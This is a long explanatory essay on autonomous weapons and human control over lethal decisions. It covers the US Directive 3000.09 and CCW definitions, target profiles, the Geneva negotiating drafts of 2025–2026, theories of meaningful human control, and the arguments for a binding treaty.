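# Human control over lethal decisions and public commitments to limit their delegation to machines

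## How a machine comes to choose a target

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Some navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles since the 1980s. Software now also searches satellite images and intercepted messages for possible targets, ranks them for a commander, and steers small drones through the last part of a strike after the radio link to the pilot is lost.

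Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that includes a working description of such a weapon, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), they agreed to continue work for another two years, but not to begin the negotiations on binding rules that many countries wanted. Advocates of public commitments argue that states, and the firms that supply them, should declare openly how much of an attack machines may decide, so that others can cite the limit when someone breaks it, whether or not it is legally binding. Defining what such a limit covers is difficult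 because a machine can take over an attack one step at a time.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a tank at the edge of a wood. Armed forces divide this work in various ways, but it can be described in six steps: find, identify, select, approve, engage and assess.

Finding means noticing that something is under the trees. Analysts used to do this by going through photographs, but software that combines many streams of data now does much of it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, MetaConstellation, from the American firm Palantir. It takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and image-recognition models then detect and follow vehicles or changes in terrain. Palantir says the system also alerts users when the data meet a rule they have set.

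The next step is identification, which means establishing whether the object is a tank, whose it is, and whether it still works. A burnt-out hull, an inflatable decoy and a tractor under a net can all look like a working tank from above. An analyst judges from the image and whatever else the unit knows about the area, while a classifier outputs a label, usually with a score for how closely the data fit it.

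Selection is the decision to attack a particular tank out of everything found. A commander can make it alone or from a list that software has ranked. A weapon can also select a target in flight, using a rule as simple as attacking the closest match.

Approval works differently, because a person always authorizes the attack at some point. Someone either approves a specific strike, such as one on a particular tank, or approves in advance whatever strikes will follow by switching the weapon on. Advance approval is still a human decision, but it is made earlier and covers more strikes.

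Engaging a target means applying force to it, which includes choosing when to fire and guiding the weapon to the target. Homing torpedoes did part of this in the Second World War. The main American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Under this policy, a weapon can track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, time the shot and guide itself to the target without counting as autonomous, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

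After the strike, an analyst may assess the result from a second drone's footage of the target, or software may compare images from before and after. A tank judged to have survived goes back on the target list, so a mistake at this step can lead directly to another strike.

### Target profiles and the loop

When a weapon identifies and selects targets itself, its crew supply a description of the target instead of picking out a particular tank. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the British advocacy group Article 36, divides the process into three parts. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, analysis checks the data against set conditions, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the data meet them. This happens within an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part.

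A weapon's target profile is the set of sensor characteristics it uses to identify a target. The profile for a tank might combine outline, size and engine heat, while the profile for an air-defence radar might be the signal the radar emits. The weapon strikes whatever matches the profile, which can include objects that are not the intended kind of target. The people who plan such an attack do not choose the specific times and places where the weapon will use force, and Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) treats this as central to the subject.

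Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage until that person approves each engagement, on the loop if the person can watch and stop the weapon but need not approve, and out of the loop if the person does neither. These terms are useful but imprecise. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. It classifies the gun as out of the loop, even though the commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and works too fast for a human to keep up. The entry concludes that the difference between being on the loop and out of it is generally one of degree.

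Official American usage has also shifted. Before the 2023 revision of the directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in US defence policy, although many people believed the policy required it. The phrase now appears in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which officials revised in April 2026 but did not publish. According to a Bloomberg report, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and describes later systems in which AI would initiate them "with human monitoring". In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational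 decisions.

### Four kinds of system in use

Ship and base defences sit furthest along the scale and are the oldest. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit the ship. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets, using radar to work out where each is heading. Crews supervise such systems and can stop them, but they seldom have time to judge each shot before the missile arrives. The crew is on the loop by design, but *Warfare* makes a fair point that in practice it is often nearly out of the loop. These weapons are relatively uncontroversial because their job is narrow. They fire at fast-moving objects in a small volume of sky.

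Loitering munitions vary widely in how much control a person has over the choice of target. They are small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area until there is something to attack, then dive on it. The American Switchblade sends video to an operator, who picks the target, so a person is in the loop. Israel's Harpy, designed in the last century, homes in on radar emissions that match its target profile, without anyone approving the particular radar.

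In a newer arrangement, a person selects the target and the weapon can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. The Bumblebee drone works this way in Ukraine, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. One attraction is that jamming the radio link no longer protects the target.

The remaining kind, the decision-support system, is software rather than a weapon. It proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to strike. Journalists have reported that the Israeli military used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify people and objects to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons. That is correct under the usual definitions, because a person decides whether to act on the list of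 targets.

Outsiders often have to guess where a real attack falls on this scale because, as A News notes, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given strike.

### Two definitions and one drone

The two most influential official definitions of "autonomous weapons" are more alike than Tan (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* by complaining that no one can agree on what the term means.

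Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system, such as Phalanx, is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, because the weapon would then be choosing among all the tanks of that model it came across.

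The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers lock on only after launch. They qualify if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile can therefore change category depending on the crew's tactics. These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, adds that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

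The Geneva characterisation came from the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in to carry out any of those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the omission of "identify" as one of the most debated issues of that session. Adding a verb narrows the class, since a system has to perform every task listed. The December draft also had no counterpart to the American operator-supervised class, so Phalanx would fit the characterisation, though the draft left room to exclude certain types of system later.

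The text that states adopted in September 2026 uses the words "is capable of". Before adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said those words govern everything that follows, and that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

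The paragraph also excludes a weapon that engages a specific target, or a specific group of targets, determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation. The paragraph still covers a weapon if people name only a category and the system works out which objects within it to attack.

Take a small strike drone with a camera and an on-board image classifier, and vary how its crew use it.

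| The drone and its crew | US directive | Geneva characterisation |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot marks one tank and the drone finishes the attack alone | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| A commander marks one formation and the drone strikes a tank within it | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| The crew load a profile for one model of tank and send the drone over an area | Autonomous, or operator-supervised if its design lets a person stop it | Inside |
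| The software could search by profile, but the army intends the drone only for tanks a pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous, if intention decides | Inside, on the chair's reading |

The definitions give different answers only in the last row, and even there the American answer is debatable. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend and autonomous weapons by what they "can" do, so this drone fits both descriptions. The Geneva answer also has a weakness, because a state could claim the exclusion for every sortie on which a pilot did mark the tank. The difference still matters in practice, because an army can change its intentions overnight without modifying the drone.

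Several states thought the exclusion was too generous. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called it a loophole because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates after launch and the further it travels. Bangladesh wanted to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. The chair's statement only partly meets that concern, since it requires people to choose the formation but not each tank in it.

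### What the law requires at the moment of the strike

Whether a weapon meets a definition of "autonomous weapon" does not determine whether an attack with it is lawful. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies either way, and its duties bind states and people, not machines.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. It protects civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight, so a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Destroying a tank may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a full apartment block. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and reduce harm, including calling off the attack when circumstances change. The International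 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus becomes a target while it carries troops, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Its outline and engine heat haven't changed, so a target profile built from them still matches.

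All three duties depend on facts that can change within minutes. Delegation is therefore better measured by how long before impact a human made the last decision, and how much that person knew about the facts at impact, than by the loop terms. A wide target profile, a long flight or a large search area increases delegation. The December draft lists much the same factors for commanders to limit: the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Phalanx and a drone that patrols a district for hours looking for "vehicles" may both count as autonomous, but the drone's crew have delegated far more to the machine.

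### Software that only proposes

Decision-support systems fall outside both definitions. The American directive applies only to weapon systems. The Geneva characterisation covers only systems that can engage a target, and software that compiles a list of targets cannot engage them.

The software can nonetheless do most of the finding and identifying, and much of the selecting. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system frames the options can displace the user's own weighing of them, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn a recommendation into a decision. An officer in the loop who approves the sixtieth name on a list that software compiled may know less about that target than a crew outside the loop know about the one radar site they have sent a Harpy to destroy.

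The boundary is also easy to cross. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes the agreed definition as covering "one or more" weapons that can work together. If an army connected its targeting software directly to a fleet of armed drones and removed the approval step, the combination would identify, select and engage targets, and would count as an autonomous weapon even though no component had changed. The classification therefore depends on one human act, and neither definition specifies what that act must consist of, so the software stays in the same category whether approval takes an hour or a few seconds.

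## What meaningful human control requires in practice

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to specify what people must contribute to an attack. People have this control when they have enough knowledge of the attack, and enough time and power over it, to be the ones who really decide it. The group Article 36 introduced the phrase into the debate in April 2013, in response to a British promise that weapons would always remain under human control. It replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what kind of control it meant, and called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks".

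In a memorandum that November, Article 36 set out what meaningful human control would require. The people who plan and carry out an attack need to know about the target area, why a particular target was proposed, and what effects the weapon will have there. One of them has to start the attack with a positive action, and they have to answer for the outcome. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is widely thought unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack.

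An officer who approves the sixtieth name on a target list without knowing why the software put it there does not exercise meaningful human control, despite being in the loop. A pilot who marks one tank and lets the drone finish the attack can still exercise it. Weapons that search an area for objects matching a target profile are harder to judge, because their crews know what kind of object the weapon will strike but not which one.

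### What the main accounts would allow

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from weapons already in use and identified three components of meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers, testers and trainers must have prepared the weapon and its operators well enough for people to control its use effectively.

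The list does not require a person to pick the individual target. A crew could send a Harpy against a radar they have not located exactly, provided they know what else transmits in the area and how the seeker tells the signals apart. The same launch would not meet the requirements if nobody had tested the seeker against civilian radars. Armed forces could adopt this account without giving up much. Its weak point is the word "sufficient", because a general and a campaigner can both accept the list and still disagree about nearly every search that lasts longer than a few minutes.

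*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. Both draw on work on free will in which people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do, and to recognize that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

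In the ICRC's bus example, the commander's reason for attacking disappears when the troops get off, so a weapon that strikes the bus anyway fails the tracking condition, even if someone is holding a stop button. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon could meet the condition if it detected the change and did not fire. The tracing condition would fail if only the engineers knew the classifier's faults and only the officers knew the village. However, there is no agreed test for whether a weapon responds to moral reasons, and judging proportionality takes more than recognizing objects. For now, the tracking condition mostly favours settings where few morally relevant facts are likely to change.

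Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues describe three kinds of practical measures for meaningful human control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. The first kind limits the weapon itself, such as the targets it may attack and how long it may run. The second limits the setting in which it is used, for example with barriers, warnings and zones that keep civilians out. The third governs how people work with the weapon, such as how they supervise it and whether they can intervene.

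These measures can partly substitute for one another. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, far from civilian traffic, needs less supervision than the same gun near an airport. On this view, an armed force could use quite autonomous machines, but it could not send an unsupervised weapon with a broad target profile to search a town for hours, because nothing in that combination limits the harm.

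### The measures in the Geneva draft

The GGE on LAWS, which negotiates in Geneva, took much the same approach as SIPRI and the ICRC. In its December 2025 draft, the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. According to the United Nations transcript of a debate at the group's final session (31 August to 4 September 2026), Belgium said this formula was already a compromise for the many delegations that had originally wanted meaningful human control.

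As an organizational measure, states should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The other measures restrict what the weapon may do.

Limits on target types work through the target profile. A weapon restricted to air-defence radars has fewer ways to hit civilians than one that strikes vehicles. The December draft also confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC wants a stricter rule that would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature". That would permit an attack on a tank but not on a bus that has become a target only through its use. The ICRC (2026) also recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Both rules would constrain an army most against an enemy who fights from houses and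 pickup trucks, since such an enemy owns few objects that are military by nature.

A limit on duration matters because the crew's knowledge goes out of date. In an earlier debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate pointed out that a state can determine only the expected circumstances of an engagement, never the exact ones, because the weather or the enemy may change them first. Singapore was arguing for more flexible wording, but its point is also a good reason to keep flights short.

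Limits on area help a commander know what the weapon will encounter, because it is easier to find out what is in two streets than in a whole district. The United States wanted commanders to be able to "adjust" an attack as well as restrict it, since moving it to another place or hour can protect civilians better than shrinking it. China objected to the limits on scale, duration and area and wanted to mention only types of target, arguing that armies can comply with the law in different ways on different battlefields. They can, but a commander who launches a long search over a wide area has less basis for expecting the attack to comply.

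A cap on the number of engagements makes the weapon's users reassess its use. Norway called the cap a very practical safeguard, because a person has to reauthorize the weapon once it reaches the limit. Denmark welcomed a proposal to delete the cap. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. A cap does add to limits on time and area, since twenty drones can make twenty strikes in one small field within ten minutes.

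The next measure prevents a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If a drone with a target profile for tanks learned in flight that fuel trucks often travel with them, it could not add the trucks to its targets on its own. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate international humanitarian law, because lawful updates can take place within limits set in advance. But a person is supposed to judge whether an added target is lawful. Belgium wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system, because otherwise an employee of the manufacturer could approve the change.

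Finally, states should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. The "and/or" means that a built-in timer can replace the ability to deactivate the weapon on command. The United States objected to "timely" because the law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed that states, where feasible, deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, wording it took from the CCW's protocol on mines. That would help with a weapon left in a field after a battle, but would do less about an attack that is going wrong while the weapon still has a military purpose. The United States did propose separate wording on cancelling engagements where feasible.

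### When a person must still be able to act

Participants in the September debate also disagreed about how long human control must last, a question that all these measures raise. The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Ireland proposed that people also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, although an autonomous weapon might abort the attack on its own.

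Norway read the Irish idea more modestly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. A missile-defence gun could satisfy this, because little that matters is likely to change in the few seconds it fires. A drone on a six-hour patrol would need a working link, or limits tight enough that no new judgement is likely to be necessary.

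Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, supports part of this reasoning, arguing that attackers cannot fully fulfil the duty to verify targets when they activate an autonomous weapon. Some of the checking then takes place after launch, and either a person or the machine has to do it. Israel took a more permissive view, in which people can exercise judgement through system design, mission planning and activation without supervising every later stage. Sri Lanka regarded such "indirect" control as a loophole.

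States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. The ICRC argued that all of them are necessary, although the details vary, and that they reflect existing military practice. Canada, Australia and Israel treated them as tools that a state may choose depending on the circumstances. The United States took a middle position, holding that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but that deactivation and intervention during an attack are sometimes infeasible.

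### What the September text kept

The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Drafts, automatic transcripts and observers' summaries show much of what happened to the measures but do not always establish the adopted wording.

By 1 September 2026, the chair had proposed wording that omitted the draft's cap on engagements, and Nigeria, Norway and others asked him to restore it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from that day, still listed the cap among the draft's limits and urged states to keep it. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair described one of the revised measures as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report. That language limits target types, duration, area and scale but has no separate cap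 on engagements, so the cap was probably not restored.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Its fate by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human legal assessment within a responsible chain of command | In the revised draft of 3 September; states later cut the reference to ethics |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Apparently kept, in wording close to the 2023 report |
| Cap on the number of engagements | Absent from the chair's proposal; probably not restored |
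| Restriction to military objects within a perimeter | No longer a separate measure at the final session; the ICRC asked for a limit to military objectives by nature |
| No significant change of mission without a human | Still present hours before adoption |
| Deactivation or self-neutralization | Still present at the final session; adopted wording unclear |

The evidence for the limit on changing the mission is a statement Türkiye made a few hours before adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Türkiye said it understood the relevant paragraph to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorized. Self-protection could become a wide exception if a weapon protects itself by firing.

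States also changed the main phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had argued that the old order could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan feared that the new order would suggest a machine could control itself, because "human" no longer comes before "control". According to the transcript, the chair's draft guarded against this by adding that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

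Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states also removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They narrowed the legal standard from all international law to international humanitarian law. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair described that standard more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", when he presented the report from the talks to the committee preparing the November conference.

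The cuts mostly concern the machine rather than its use, so the text is weaker by Horowitz and Scharre's standard, which includes design and testing. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) called users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. The December draft recommended, separately from states' legal obligations, that they ensure operators and others in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In September the chair changed the wording so that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. A commander could launch a weapon that meets this test without understanding it.

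### A search area with invented numbers

The limits on area and duration can do a great deal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a munition searches an area that contains 60 civilian vehicles and no tank, and its camera looks at each vehicle 10 times. On each look, the classifier has a 0.5% chance of wrongly matching the vehicle to its target profile. The chance that a vehicle gets through all 10 looks without a false match is 0.995^10, or about 95.1%. The expected number of vehicles with at least one false match is therefore

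60 × (1 − 0.995^10) ≈ 2.9.

Now suppose the commander shrinks the area until it contains 12 vehicles, and shortens the flight so that the camera looks at each one twice. The expected number falls to

12 × (1 − 0.995^2) ≈ 0.12.

The classifier is the same in both cases. To get this result in the wide search, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 0.5% to about 0.02%.

A munition that dives on its first match can hit only one vehicle, so the chance of at least one false match is more informative, and it falls from about 95% to about 11%. The figure of 2.9 matters more for a drone that carries several missiles, where a cap on engagements would also help. With a cap of one, the drone would have to stop after the first strike, and someone might notice that it had hit a van.

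A supervisor who has a stop button but leaves the wide search unchanged would have to catch about 96% of the false matches to bring 2.9 down to 0.12, perhaps with only seconds for each and over a link that the enemy may jam. Experiments on operators give reason to doubt that people could do this. Limits that a commander sets before launch can therefore prevent more errors than a stop button.

The calculation assumes that each look is independent. But classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, so one that mistakes a particular lorry for a tank will often mistake it for one again from a similar angle. If every later look repeated the result of the first, the expected numbers would be 0.3 and 0.06. The smaller area would still cut the risk to a fifth, but looking at each vehicle fewer times would make no difference.

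Narrowing the search area makes a munition less likely to find a real tank. Limits set in advance also cannot account for changes during the flight, such as a crew climbing out with their hands up. A stop button could help if someone sees the crew in time.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" had won wide support without any agreement on what it requires. One state might take it to mean that a person approves each action, another that a person can veto the weapon's actions, and a third that the original programming is enough control. All three could endorse the phrase without changing what they do. Crootof proposed keeping the phrase but treating existing humanitarian law as a minimum, so that no interpretation could weaken the protection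 people already have.

The American government has made a similar objection in Geneva. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a new term, that the law does not require it, and that states interpret such terms differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and specific measures that help implement them.

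Panama answered in September that human control is neither new nor vague, because states have discussed it for more than ten years. This reply is weak because states at the same session still disagreed on a question as basic as whether control exercised entirely before launch can be enough.

The law of war already relies on open terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and no treaty attaches a number to either. Armed forces make such terms usable through rules, training and the study of past cases, and they could do the same for human control. The specific measures the United States asked for make up much of what supporters of human control want, but the two sides disagree about which should be obligatory.

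Part of the objection still holds. The ICRC noted that the draft measures set no maximum area or time. A state could let a weapon search a whole province for twenty hours, call those figures its limits, and claim to have complied. Ukraine told the group that leaving control and judgement undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but it opposed removing the criteria already in the text because some actors would exploit the gap. The group may still add detail, since states have given it two years to develop an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

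A state could already publish limits for a particular weapon in a particular setting. For example, it could commit to using the weapon only against armoured vehicles, for no more than fifteen minutes, within an area of two square kilometres, and for a single engagement. People would still argue about whether those limits were strict enough, but they would know what the state had promised.

### Command instead of control

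Others would replace control with command. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt notes that some operations move too fast for people to follow, while others last too long for anyone to stay alert. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide in advance what treatment they would accept. Commanders would work out beforehand, with time to deliberate, what a system may do and under what conditions.

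The war in Ukraine has strengthened the practical case for basing human control on command. According to a 2026 article published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead", but commanders remain responsible for their operations. An approach based on command suits drones that lose their radio links, and it does not require a person to supervise a machine that acts too fast to follow. It also resembles ordinary military practice, since generals do not control every shot their soldiers fire.

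The comparison with soldiers has limits, however. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order or notice that an enemy is surrendering. The law can also hold a commander responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a weapon cannot commit a crime, so if it strikes a bus, the case against the commander depends on what the commander knew and intended. Sri Lanka warned in September that attributing individual responsibility for an algorithm's failure becomes very difficult when control is purely technical.

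When the group debated what it means to give effect to human judgement, Pakistan gave a more fundamental reply, distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If care were enough, a commander who planned diligently would have met the obligation whatever the weapon then did. According to another article from the Lieber Institute, an enemy who hacks a system can also leave people in command while corrupting the information they need for that command to be meaningful. That danger applies just as much to an operator who approves each strike.

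Devitt's directives would avoid much of this criticism if they set firm limits that the weapon could not exceed. Such a directive would have to specify the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of engagements and what happens if the link fails. Supporters of meaningful human control already ask for largely the same measures. Replacing "control" with "command" would make a practical difference mainly if it allowed a commander to launch a weapon without those limits and still count as responsible for the attack.

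## The case for a binding treaty

The September text is not binding, so states can ignore its limits. A treaty would turn such limits into law. Its supporters include UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the ICRC, campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, and states including Austria and Brazil. In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for new law, and according to Stop Killer Robots, Guterres asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. In the preparatory debate recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said it wanted the legal clarity of a treaty instead of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

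Supporters of a treaty rely mainly on four arguments, about prediction, responsibility, dignity and the spread of cheap weapons.

### Effects that nobody can predict

The law forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as it requires, and attackers can limit only the effects they can anticipate. But according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of an autonomous weapon "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. Supporters of a treaty conclude that an attack is unlawful whenever the weapon, its target profile or the surroundings prevent users from anticipating the effects, and that a treaty should ban weapons whose effects users can never anticipate.

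An autonomous weapon's errors are harder to anticipate than a shell's, though a critic can reply that no weapon is fully predictable. A gunner who fires a shell ten miles knows only roughly where it will land, and the law accepts this, but the shell will land around a point that a person chose, so the gunner can find out what is nearby. A classifier can mistake anything in the search area that resembles the target profile for a target. A commander might know from tests that about 95 strikes in 100 will hit tanks and still have no idea which vehicles the other five will hit. This difference shrinks as the search area gets smaller and the target profile gets narrower, so the argument supports banning some weapons and limiting the rest.

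Critics also ask why a second prohibition is needed when the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC partly agrees, since it describes the July 2026 draft's ban on unpredictable weapons as a way of putting the existing rule into practice. But the existing rule does not specify how much a user must know. The July draft went further by requiring states to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions and to ensure that the weapons were adequately predictable and reliable. States deleted the references to predictability and reliability in September.

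The 1995 CCW protocol against blinding lasers is a precedent for adding a specific rule to a general one. International law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but after the protocol, its parties no longer had to argue about whether deliberate blinding counted as unnecessary suffering.

### Who answers for a mistake

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from *Killer Robots* (2007), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. He held that people can fight a war justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths they cause. His example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could choose the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it does after it has learned from experience. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this target.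 The machine cannot be held responsible either, because nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths. He compared them with child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do.

The obvious objection is that the commander is responsible, because an officer who launches a weapon with a known error rate has chosen to impose that risk, much like one who orders an artillery barrage. This objection works well against current weapons, since a classifier that mistakes a lorry for a tank is closer to a faulty fuse than to the machines Sparrow had in mind, which act for reasons of their own. More general AI systems could bring weapons nearer to those machines. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller went further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that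 the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death.

Sparrow's supporters can answer that people who are morally responsible for a death often cannot be held legally responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who relied on good test results would probably not be guilty of one, and neither would the engineers. The state would still be responsible, but civilians seldom collect compensation from a foreign army. This legal gap already exists for bombs with faulty fuses. Autonomous weapons could widen it by causing many wrongful deaths that the law would treat as accidents.

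This is a better argument for naming a responsible commander in advance and keeping good records than for banning the weapons outright. The September text includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript. But it no longer mentions explainability or traceability. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, these were meant to help investigators understand how a system reached a targeting decision. Without records of that process, a court might never learn what went wrong, even though it would know whom to question.

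### Killing by sensor match

In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, this report first put autonomous weapons on the formal international agenda. Heyns asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. He thought a human had to decide whether to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death.

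The American philosopher Peter Asaro had reached a similar view on legal grounds in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless people determine that it is legitimate "in each and every case".

Both writers assume that respecting a person's dignity requires another person to consider whether to kill them. When a weapon fires because sensor data match a target profile, nobody considers whether to kill that particular person. On their assumption, the killing denies the victim's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot the same person.

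Ordinary warfare often falls short of this standard too. Bomber crews rarely see the people they kill, and a gunner may know nothing about the men in a trench except that they are there. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that it makes little difference to victims whether the weapon that kills them has a crew. Someone in a besieged town might reasonably prefer whichever weapon is less likely to hit her house.

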